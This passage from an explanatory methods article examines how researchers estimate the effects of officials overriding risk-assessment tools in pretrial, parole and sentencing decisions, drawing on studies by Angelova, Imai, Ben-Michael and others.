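The third assumption is *monotonicity*, which means that an official who overrides the tool more often would override it in every case where an official who overrides less often would. In effect, all officials rank cases in the same order and differ only in how readily they override. The assumption fails when officials differ in skill, because they then rank cases differently.

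Suppose B is better than A at spotting people whom strict supervision would help. Of every 100 parolees, both would move up the same 6. A would also move up 24 others, on whom strict supervision has no effect. B would also move up 4 whom A would leave alone, and strict supervision lowers their chance of arrest by 50 points. B's overrides of these 4 prevent 2 arrests, so if 50% of B's cases have a new arrest, 52% of A's do. The formula gives

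(52 − 50) / (0.30 − 0.10) = +10 percentage points

In this example, strict supervision harms nobody and helps four people a great deal, but it appears to cause arrests because the formula counts the two arrests that A failed to prevent as caused by A's additional overrides.

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, propose a joint test of exclusion and monotonicity, so a rejection doesn't show which assumption failed. If both hold, and two officials have the same override rate, the people whose cases they handle should be arrested at the same rate, apart from chance. If the override rates differ by 20 percentage points, the arrest rates should differ by no more than 20 points, because only people whose decision would differ between the two officials can have a different outcome. In Miami-Dade, Chyn and colleagues rejected the two assumptions jointly at the 1%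 level, because which judge handled a case predicted conviction even after they accounted for each judge's release rate.

A weaker condition, *average monotonicity*, is sometimes enough. It allows exceptions to strict monotonicity, provided that for each person, the officials who would override have a higher average override rate than those who would not. Suppose four officials have override rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and only the second and fourth would move a certain parolee up. Strict monotonicity fails because the third overrides more often than the second but would leave this person alone. But the two who would override have an average rate of 30%, compared with 20% for the other two, so average monotonicity holds. The estimate is then a proper average of effects, though it gives some people more weight than others.

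Chyn and colleagues consider average monotonicity more realistic than strict monotonicity, and cite supporting work by Sigstad on panels of judges. With only two officials, however, the two conditions are identical. Average monotonicity is also doubtful if the officials who override least are the most skilled, because they may override in cases where the frequent overriders would not.

### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

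Angelova and colleagues avoid assuming monotonicity by asking how well judges choose whom to release, which is one of the four questions an agency might have about overrides. The idea of comparing judges with an algorithm at equal release rates comes from earlier work, including *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). That paper's simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by about 42% without more crime. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study already had a tool's recommendation, so the comparison shows how much their discretion improves or worsens decisions compared with following the tool.

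For judge *j*, the measure is

gap = E[Y(0) | D_j = 0] − E[Y(0) | S ≤ s_j]

As before, Y(0) is a defendant's outcome if released, and D_j = 0 means release. The cutoff s_j is the score at which the tool would release the same share of defendants as the judge. A positive gap means the defendants the judge releases do worse than those the tool would release.

A judge has a gap only if she ranks defendants by risk differently from the tool. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 85% of defendants, but a judge releases only the 75% with the lowest scores. She makes many harsh overrides, but her gap is zero because her ranking is the same as the tool's.

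The study covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Sixty-two judges handled them in rotating shifts, day and night. A pretrial report gave each judge the tool's scores and recommendation, along with facts the tool did not use, such as homelessness or a description of the charge. Angelova and colleagues write that judges generally made their decisions from this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

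The tool recommended release in about 85% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations. The tool still affected their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff for detention.

### Estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved

The first half of the formula is easy to calculate, because the court records what each judge's released defendants did. The second half requires the outcomes of everyone with a score up to s_j, including people whom judges jailed.

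If a judge released every defendant at a given score, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the tool's rate at that score. Because judges draw similar cases, that rate would apply to every judge in the study. Few judges are so lenient, so Angelova and colleagues extrapolate. They plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, fit a straight line, and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%.

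Suppose judges who release 75% of defendants have an average misconduct rate of 16.0%, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 15.2%. A straight line through these two rates falls 0.8 percentage points as the release rate rises by 15, so it reaches about 14.7% at 100% release. Judges with the same release rate may release different people, which puts some judges above the line and others below it. The method allows for this variation, but it assumes that the average relationship continues in a straight line up to 100%.

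Angelova and colleagues repeat this for nine possible cutoffs. The table shows five of them. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 1.0 points.

| Share of defendants the tool would release | Estimated misconduct among them |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (the tool's actual cutoff) | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

A judge who released 80% of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 16% would therefore have a gap of about 3 points.

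### Most judges did worse than the tool

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher among the people judges released than it would have been if people had been released according to the tool at the same rates (standard error 0.5). Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. For nearly 70% of judges, misconduct was higher than if they had released the same number of people at random.

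The 70% and the other detailed figures here come from a 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they repeat the 90% and 10% and write that "most" judges' overrides are no better than random.

A judge does worse than random when the people she releases are riskier than the people she jails. This calculation uses all of a judge's releases, including those the tool recommended, although Angelova and colleagues describe the result as one about overrides.

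The shares of better and worse judges also depend on a correction for chance. In the raw data, about 76% of judges had more misconduct among their defendants than the tool would have had. Some of the other judges were probably lucky, especially those with few cases, and the correction raises the share to 90%. The correction assumes that the true gaps between judges and the tool follow a bell curve, though a second method that allows a more flexible shape gives 92%. The 90% estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the share of judges who did better than the tool could be close to zero or above 20%.

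NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the working paper, concludes that a skilled person and an algorithm can do better together than the algorithm alone. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger than the evidence that some of them beat the tool. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the gap in the first half predicted the gap in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for noise. But judges could differ consistently in skill even if all of them did worse than the tool.

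### What distinguished the better judges

The data are too noisy to identify the best 10% of judges individually. Angelova and colleagues instead split the judges into two groups. The first contains the 43 judges with an estimated probability of at least 90% of doing worse than the tool. The second contains the other 19, some of whom may also have done worse. The average gap was +3.5 points in the first group and −1.5 points in the second.

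The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts the tool uses. To test whether those facts explained the difference in performance, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the tool's inputs. The two models performed almost equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The 19 judges did better than their model and the 43 did worse than theirs, so the difference seems to come from how judges use information the tool lacks.

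The 43 judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong sign of risk. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points among the 43 but not among the 19. This difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better group reported giving less weight to race and gender, and more to mental health, drug problems and financial resources. Former police officers had gaps about 2.5 points larger than other judges. Experience, political party and having a law degree did not significantly predict performance.

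The better judges also attached different conditions to release. At the same risk score, they were 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some of these judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions about whom to release. The formula relies on the exclusion assumption that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge made the decision.

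### How much depends on the extrapolation?

Without the extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. It would be 98% if none of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, and 0% if all of them would have. Angelova and colleagues reply that these extremes ignore the random assignment of judges, which is the study's main source of information. As a compromise, they also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and then assumed the best or worst about the few people that judge would jail. This puts the share between 87% and 90%. At low scores, the method requires almost no assumptions because at least one judge usually released everyone.

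The table shows the results when they changed other parts of the analysis.

| Version | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |
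| Other charges only | 81% | 80% |

The first result is stable, but the second varies from 14% to 92%. Its standard error in the main estimate is also 14 points.

Some arithmetic with the published averages shows why the two results differ so much in strength. Judges released 82.8% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, as the line implies, the rate *x* among the jailed 17.2% satisfies

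0.828 × 15.9 + 0.172 × *x* = 14.7

so *x* is about 9%. The jailed defendants had about 16 earlier arrests each on average, compared with 8 for those released, yet they would supposedly have misbehaved little more than half as often. That is hard to believe. The margin of error allows anything up to about 20%, so the jailed people may well have been as risky as the rest or riskier, in which case the average judge did no worse than random.

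The comparison with the tool does not need the jailed people to be so safe. Where the tool recommended release, judges released 88.2% of defendants, of whom about 14.4% missed court or were arrested again. For the tool's policy to produce the same 15.9% as the judges, the rate among the other 11.8% would have to be

(15.9 − 0.882 × 14.4) / 0.118 = 27%

That is nearly twice the rate among people whom judges released on the same recommendation, and close to the 29% among people released against a recommendation to detain. For the rate to be that high, judges would have to be very good at picking out dangerous people with low scores. The conclusion that the average judge ranks defendants less accurately than the tool would therefore hold even if the extrapolation were off by a fairly large amount.

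### Other aims, and money bail

A judge who looks unskilled may have other goals, such as preventing violence more than missed court dates, or keeping parents out of jail. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. They also repeat the analysis with violent arrests alone, where 94% of judges do worse than the tool, and with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, where 91% do. When they analyse defendants separately by race, age, education and type of charge, at least 74% of judges do worse than the tool in every group.

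Among defendants who posed the same risk, about two-thirds of judges had larger gaps between white and non-white release rates than the tool would have had. The more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps, so the less accurate judges do not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial equality.

These checks cover only aims that relate to facts in the file, so a judge who made allowances for people with jobs or children would still look less skilled. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge with other aims would fail the legal standard but might still judge risk correctly.

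Money bail is a bigger problem for interpretation. The study counts defendants as released if they left jail at any point before the case ended, so when a judge sets bail, whether a defendant counts as released depends on whether they can pay. Among the people released against a recommendation to detain, 82% had paid money bail. Judges released only about 9% of the defendants in this high-risk group without requiring money. The 54% override rate therefore includes many decisions in which the judge may have wanted the person to stay in jail.

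A judge's gap therefore partly reflects whether the defendants who can pay are also the low-risk ones. Angelova and colleagues treat this as part of the judge's skill, because a good judge would anticipate who can pay. The better group's advantage was 4.6 points among defendants released on money bail and 2.9 points among those released without it, so money bail is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the groups.

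### Skill and the effect of an override

A gap measures how a judge ranks defendants, so it can be zero even when her overrides have large effects. The judge who releases the 75 lowest-scoring defendants of every 100, when the tool recommends releasing 85, jails 10 people against the recommendation. If each of them would have had a 20% chance of misconduct, her overrides prevent 2 cases on average and jail 8 people who would have behaved well. Her gap is still zero, because the method compares her with a tool that also releases 75.

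A positive gap also does not mean that a given override was a mistake. If the defendants a judge releases do 3 points worse than those the tool would release, she may still be right about everyone she jails because of a threat to a witness. Her mistakes may be in cases involving people without telephones.

A lower misconduct rate among released defendants also doesn't necessarily mean fewer cases of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the rate from 15.9% to 14.7% but raise the number of cases from 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

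The extrapolation can nevertheless give a rough answer to the original question about overrides, although Angelova and colleagues do not use it this way. For defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, the line gives an average misconduct rate of 13.8% if all had been released. Judges released 88.2% of them, with a rate of 14.4%. The remaining 11.8%, who received harsh overrides, would therefore have had a rate of

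(13.8 − 0.882 × 14.4) / 0.118 = 9%

Jail prevents nearly all pretrial misconduct, so this estimate implies that 100 harsh overrides stopped about 9 people (95% confidence interval 0 to about 22) from missing court or being arrested again, and jailed about 91 who would have done neither. Unlike an instrumental variable estimate, this estimate includes the defendants whom every judge would have jailed.

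Estimating the effect of lenient overrides requires no extrapolation. About 29% of the people released against a recommendation to detain missed court or were arrested again, so every 100 of these overrides added about 29 such cases.

Together these figures estimate the effect of allowing overrides in this city. For every 100 defendants, about 8 lenient overrides added 2.4 cases of misconduct and 10 harsh ones prevented 0.9. Compared with always following the tool, overrides led to about 1.5 more cases per 100 defendants (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 3) and nearly 2 more people in jail. The estimate for harsh overrides depends on the same straight line that made the jailed defendants look implausibly safe. If people who received harsh overrides were as risky as those released on the same recommendation, the overrides would have prevented about 1.4 cases instead of 0.9, and the net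 increase would be about 1 case.

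## What is learned when the recommendation itself varies by chance?

Researchers can show officials a tool's recommendation in a random half of cases and hide it in the rest. This measures the effect of showing the recommendation, but it does not randomise overrides, because officials still choose which cases to override. In trials in Wisconsin and Utah, judges' decisions matched the recommendation somewhat more often when they saw it, with no clear change in new arrests. To measure the effect of overrides directly, researchers would have to use a lottery to decide which overrides take effect.

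### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports the first field experiment with the Public Safety Assessment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not choose a case's group, because only the clerk knew the next number.

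The published results cover 1,891 people at their first hearing, with a year of follow-up. The judge could release a defendant on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts used for this table.

| Departures from the recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Bail required where the tool recommended release | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
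| Release where the tool recommended bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| All departures | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

Showing judges the recommendation reduced departures from it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, so the share of defendants who had to post bail hardly changed. The next table uses the counts in the paper by Imai and colleagues.

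| Outcome | Hidden | Shown | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−3.5 to +4.3) |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to +3.4) |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to +3.2) |
| Missed court date | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to +4.6) |

The figures for missed court dates are the least reliable. Ben-Michael and colleagues use updated data on the same number of cases, and in those data only 18% of defendants missed a court date.

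A recommendation can have a much larger effect where judges rarely release anyone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues describe an older bail trial, apparently the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A simple risk tool, together with phone reminders, raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates.

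### Judges' errors with and without the tool

A judge can err by releasing someone who is then arrested, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have been arrested without it. Court records show only the first error, but Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a trial of this kind can still measure how much showing judges the recommendation changes how often each error occurs.

Let *s* be the share of defendants who would have no new arrest if released. Chance formed the two groups, so *s* is the same in both, apart from sampling error. In the Dane County counts, judges released 52.39% of defendants without a later arrest when the recommendation was hidden, and 53.06% when it was shown. The rates of unnecessary bail are therefore

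hidden: *s* − 52.39

shown: *s* − 53.06

Nobody knows *s*, but it cancels in the subtraction, so showing the recommendation reduced unnecessary bail by 0.67 points. Releases followed by an arrest fell by 1.07 points, from 22.38% to 21.31%. If both errors count equally, the total error rate fell by 1.74 points, but the change was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −9.0 to +5.5). Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change using updated data and adjusting for defendants' characteristics.

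They call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a useful improvement. According to their *Supporting Information*, a trial with 2,000 cases has only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the error rate, and 5,000 cases would raise that chance to 62%.

The same supplement also tests whether judges override correctly and finds no significant evidence that they do. But the test compares departures with and without the recommendation in view, so it gives zero for a judge who makes the same excellent departures either way.

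### Why the tool acting alone can only be bounded

Judges decided every case in the trial, so the tool's error rate has to be estimated from those cases. Where the tool and the judge agree, they make the same errors. Where the tool recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, the records show which of them was right. That information is missing where the judge required bail and the tool would have released the defendant.

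In the group with hidden recommendations, the judge departed from the tool towards release in 195 cases and towards bail in 89. If 65 of the 195 released defendants had a new arrest, the tool would have avoided those 65 errors but required unnecessary bail from the other 130, for a net 65 more errors than the judge. In the remaining 89 cases, the tool would have made 89 more errors if all those defendants would have been arrested after release, and 89 fewer if none would. In total, the tool could have made anywhere from 24 fewer errors to 154 more, or −2.5 to +16.3 percentage points.

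The other half of the trial narrows this range from 19 points wide to at most about 15. Judges who saw the recommendation released more of the people the tool would have released, so fewer outcomes are missing in their group. Because the groups are alike, those outcomes also inform the comparison for the first group. Without a second group, the range can be too wide to use. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed Pennsylvania records in which, in 27% of cases, judges had imprisoned people whom a tool predicted would not be rearrested. The range there was about 54 points wide and included zero.

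Some conclusions hold anywhere in the range. In the example, the tool requires unnecessary bail from at least 130 − 89 = 41 more people than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found, in the real data, that the tool alone would have produced significantly more unnecessary bail. Whether it would have made more errors overall depends on the weight ℓ given to unnecessary bail. For new arrests, the judge did better once ℓ reached 1.78. Below that, the data did not show which did better.

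That is weak evidence that the judge recognises risk better than the tool. The tool recommended bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%, so we would expect the tool to produce more unnecessary bail even if it ranked defendants better. The comparison by Angelova and colleagues holds release rates equal, which may be why it favours the tool. In the *Supporting Information*, never requiring bail also beats the judge once ℓ is above roughly 2, which includes the weight of 3 at which the judge beats the tool.

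The same method can assess any rule that researchers can apply to the case files. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an older language model, which also required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. They also looked for cases where showing the judge the recommendation would help, and found them only among defendants with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. Showing it only in those cases would reduce the error rate by about 1 percentage point.

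### Principal strata

Safe, preventable and risky cases are examples of *principal strata*, groups defined by what people would do under each possible decision. They matter because a recommendation can improve decisions without changing the number of strict decisions. The table gives an invented example with 100 defendants.

| Stratum | New arrest if released? | New arrest under bail? | People | Bail, recommendation hidden | Bail, recommendation shown |
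|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 60 | 15 | 12 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Risky | Yes | Yes | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 100 | 33 | 32 |

When judges see the recommendation, they require bail from three fewer safe people and from two more people whose new arrests bail would prevent. The number of people required to post bail falls only from 33 to 32, and new arrests fall from 32 to 30.

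A trial can recover both changes if bail never causes an arrest. The fall in arrests shows the two additional preventable cases, and the rise from 45 to 48 in people released without an arrest shows the three safe ones. The trial cannot show that there were 20 preventable people and 60 safe ones to begin with, so it gives the direction of each change but not the share of the stratum affected.

To estimate those shares, Imai and colleagues assume that the case file contains every fact that both influenced the judge and predicts arrests. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, which the file omits, so Imai and colleagues also test how much such facts could change the results. They found suggestive evidence that the recommendation made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men.

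### The Utah trial

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger trial of the same tool, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The trial randomly assigned whether judges would see each defendant's assessment. The table shows how the cases divided and the share of each group rearrested within two years.

| Recommendation and decision | Hidden: share of cases | Hidden: new arrest | Shown: share of cases | Shown: new arrest |
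|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 9.8% | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| Release recommended, judge required bail | 52.7% | 14.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| Release not recommended, judge required bail | 29.0% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 23.9% |

Utah's judges were far stricter than the tool. When it recommended release, they required bail in about 80% of cases if they were not shown the recommendation and in 72% if they were. Showing judges the recommendation raised the overall release rate from 18.3% to 23.6%. New arrests rose from about 16.3% to 17.1%, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence interval −0.6 to +2.3 points).

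When judges knew the tool recommended release, 14.8% of people had a new arrest after a harsh override and 11.8% after release. Judges chose who went into each group, so selection bias affects this comparison despite the trial.

The trial can, however, give a rough estimate for harsh overrides that judges abandon when they see the recommendation. Where the tool recommended release, showing this raised the release rate from 20.2% to 28.1% and new arrests from about 13.2% to 14.0%. If the recommendation affects arrests only through the decision, and never makes a judge stricter when it favours release, the effect of requiring bail in the abandoned cases is

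(13.15 − 13.96) / (0.281 − 0.202) = −10 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −31 to +11, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The estimate also leaves out the 72% of release recommendations that judges overrode after seeing them. Like an estimate for compliers at a cutoff, it covers only people whose official deferred to the recommendation.

Utah offers another way to study the overridden cases. Judges there decided from paper files without a hearing, and Imai and colleagues obtained those files, including the police officer's account of each arrest. They used a language model to turn the accounts into data for statistical adjustment. If these data capture everything that influenced both the decision and later arrests, the difference in later arrests between overridden and followed cases with the same data is the effect of the override. This assumption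 is far more plausible than in Dane County, but it still fails if a judge noticed something in an account that the data omit.

Imai and colleagues use the assumption to compare judges with and without the tool under different weights for new arrests and bail. They include provoked cases, where bail itself leads to an arrest, as a fourth stratum. Suppose a new arrest counts as a loss of 1 and requiring bail as a loss of 0.3. In a preventable case, the loss is 0.3 with bail and 1 with release, so bail is better. If the person would be arrested either way, the losses are 1.3 and 1, so release is better. A risk score treats the people in these two cases alike because both would be arrested if released.

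The comparison between the two systems depended on the harms that the researchers assumed. Judges with the tool generally looked better as the assumed harm of bail rose, since the tool made them more lenient. For many combinations of assumed harms, the data could not show which system was better.

### Mistakes in sentencing worksheets

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, found unplanned variation in sentencing recommendations. Court staff sometimes make mistakes on the worksheets they use to calculate the sentence that guidelines recommend, so similar cases can reach the judge with different recommendations.

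Suppose the correct recommendation for a group of burglary cases is 24 months, but some of the worksheets list 30 by mistake. If judges give average sentences of 24 months when the worksheet is correct and 27 when it is wrong, the six-month error has raised sentences by half that amount. The facts of the crimes do not explain the difference, so it measures how far judges defer to the recommendation.

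This approach works only if the mistakes are unrelated to anything else that affects the sentence. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* reports fewer errors for common types of offence and among staff who complete more worksheets, so researchers need to compare cases of the same type, prepared by similarly experienced staff. They also need to rule out deliberate changes, such as those that one of Riley's officers made to defendants' answers.

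We can learn little from worksheet errors about the cases in which judges depart from the recommendation. Suppose the worksheet recommends 30 months by mistake, when the correct recommendation is 24. A judge who gives 24 months may have noticed the error, or may have wanted 24 months regardless of the recommendation. In either case the sentence is recorded as a lenient override, although it matches the correct recommendation.

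Researchers could also compare later offending after correct and incorrect worksheets, but any difference would come from people whose sentences changed because of the mistake. The article finds that parole boards offset much of the guidelines' remaining influence on time served, so the difference might be too small to detect. If two people with different sentences leave prison at about the same time, their time in custody differs little, and so has little effect on differences in their later offending.

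### Letting chance decide whether an override stands

A direct test would begin after the official has decided to override. A parole officer records the proposed level of supervision and the reason, and then a lottery determines whether the override stands or the recommendation applies. For harsh overrides, the effect is

E[Y | proposed, stands] − E[Y | proposed, cancelled]

Officers wanted to override the tool in both groups, so whatever they noticed about these people is equally common in each. The estimate covers exactly the people cutoff designs leave out. None of the trials described above randomised overrides in this way.

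With an arrest rate near 50%, the test would need about 3,100 proposed overrides for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5 percentage points. Georgia's officers made roughly 1,850 harsh overrides among the parolees in Assamidanov and Powell's study, enough to detect an effect of 6 or 7 points. An agency could cancel fewer overrides by letting 90% of them stand, but it would then need almost three times as many cases.

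The law is a serious obstacle to randomly cancelling judges' overrides. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a risk score in Loomis's case because the score had not determined the sentence. If a judge's override were cancelled, the tool's recommendation would determine the outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that researchers can randomize whether a recommendation is shown even where a human must make the final decision. Randomly cancelling overrides fits better where an agency already controls its own staff's decisions, as in federal supervision.

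The ethical objections depend on the direction of the override. Cancelling a harsh override gives a person the milder treatment that the agency's policy recommends, but exposes others to a risk that an official thought worth preventing. Cancelling a lenient override restricts someone's freedom when an official considered that unnecessary. There is little reason to cancel lenient overrides in pretrial cases, because researchers can already estimate their effect from court records. Researchers cannot do this for parole cases, so the case for testing lenient overrides is stronger there.

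The best argument for a lottery is that nobody knows whether the overrides help. That argument is weak when an officer has specific evidence of danger, such as a threat against a former partner, so an agency would have to exempt such cases. The results would then not apply to the exempted cases, which may be the ones where harsh overrides do the most good.

Officials could also undermine the test. An officer who expects the lottery to cancel half of all overrides might propose more of them, change answers to move the score, or watch a person closely even after the override is canceled. Researchers would need to record scores before the lottery and count the meetings that actually take place, whether or not the override stands.

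A milder version would randomly send some proposed overrides to a second official for review. The reviewer could still approve any override, so the lottery would never force a decision that both officials thought dangerous. Comparing all reviewed proposals with all unreviewed ones would estimate the effect of adding a review. If the review affects people only by cancelling overrides, dividing that effect by the share of reviewed proposals that are cancelled would estimate the average effect of those cancellations. The estimate would not cover overrides that reviewers approve.
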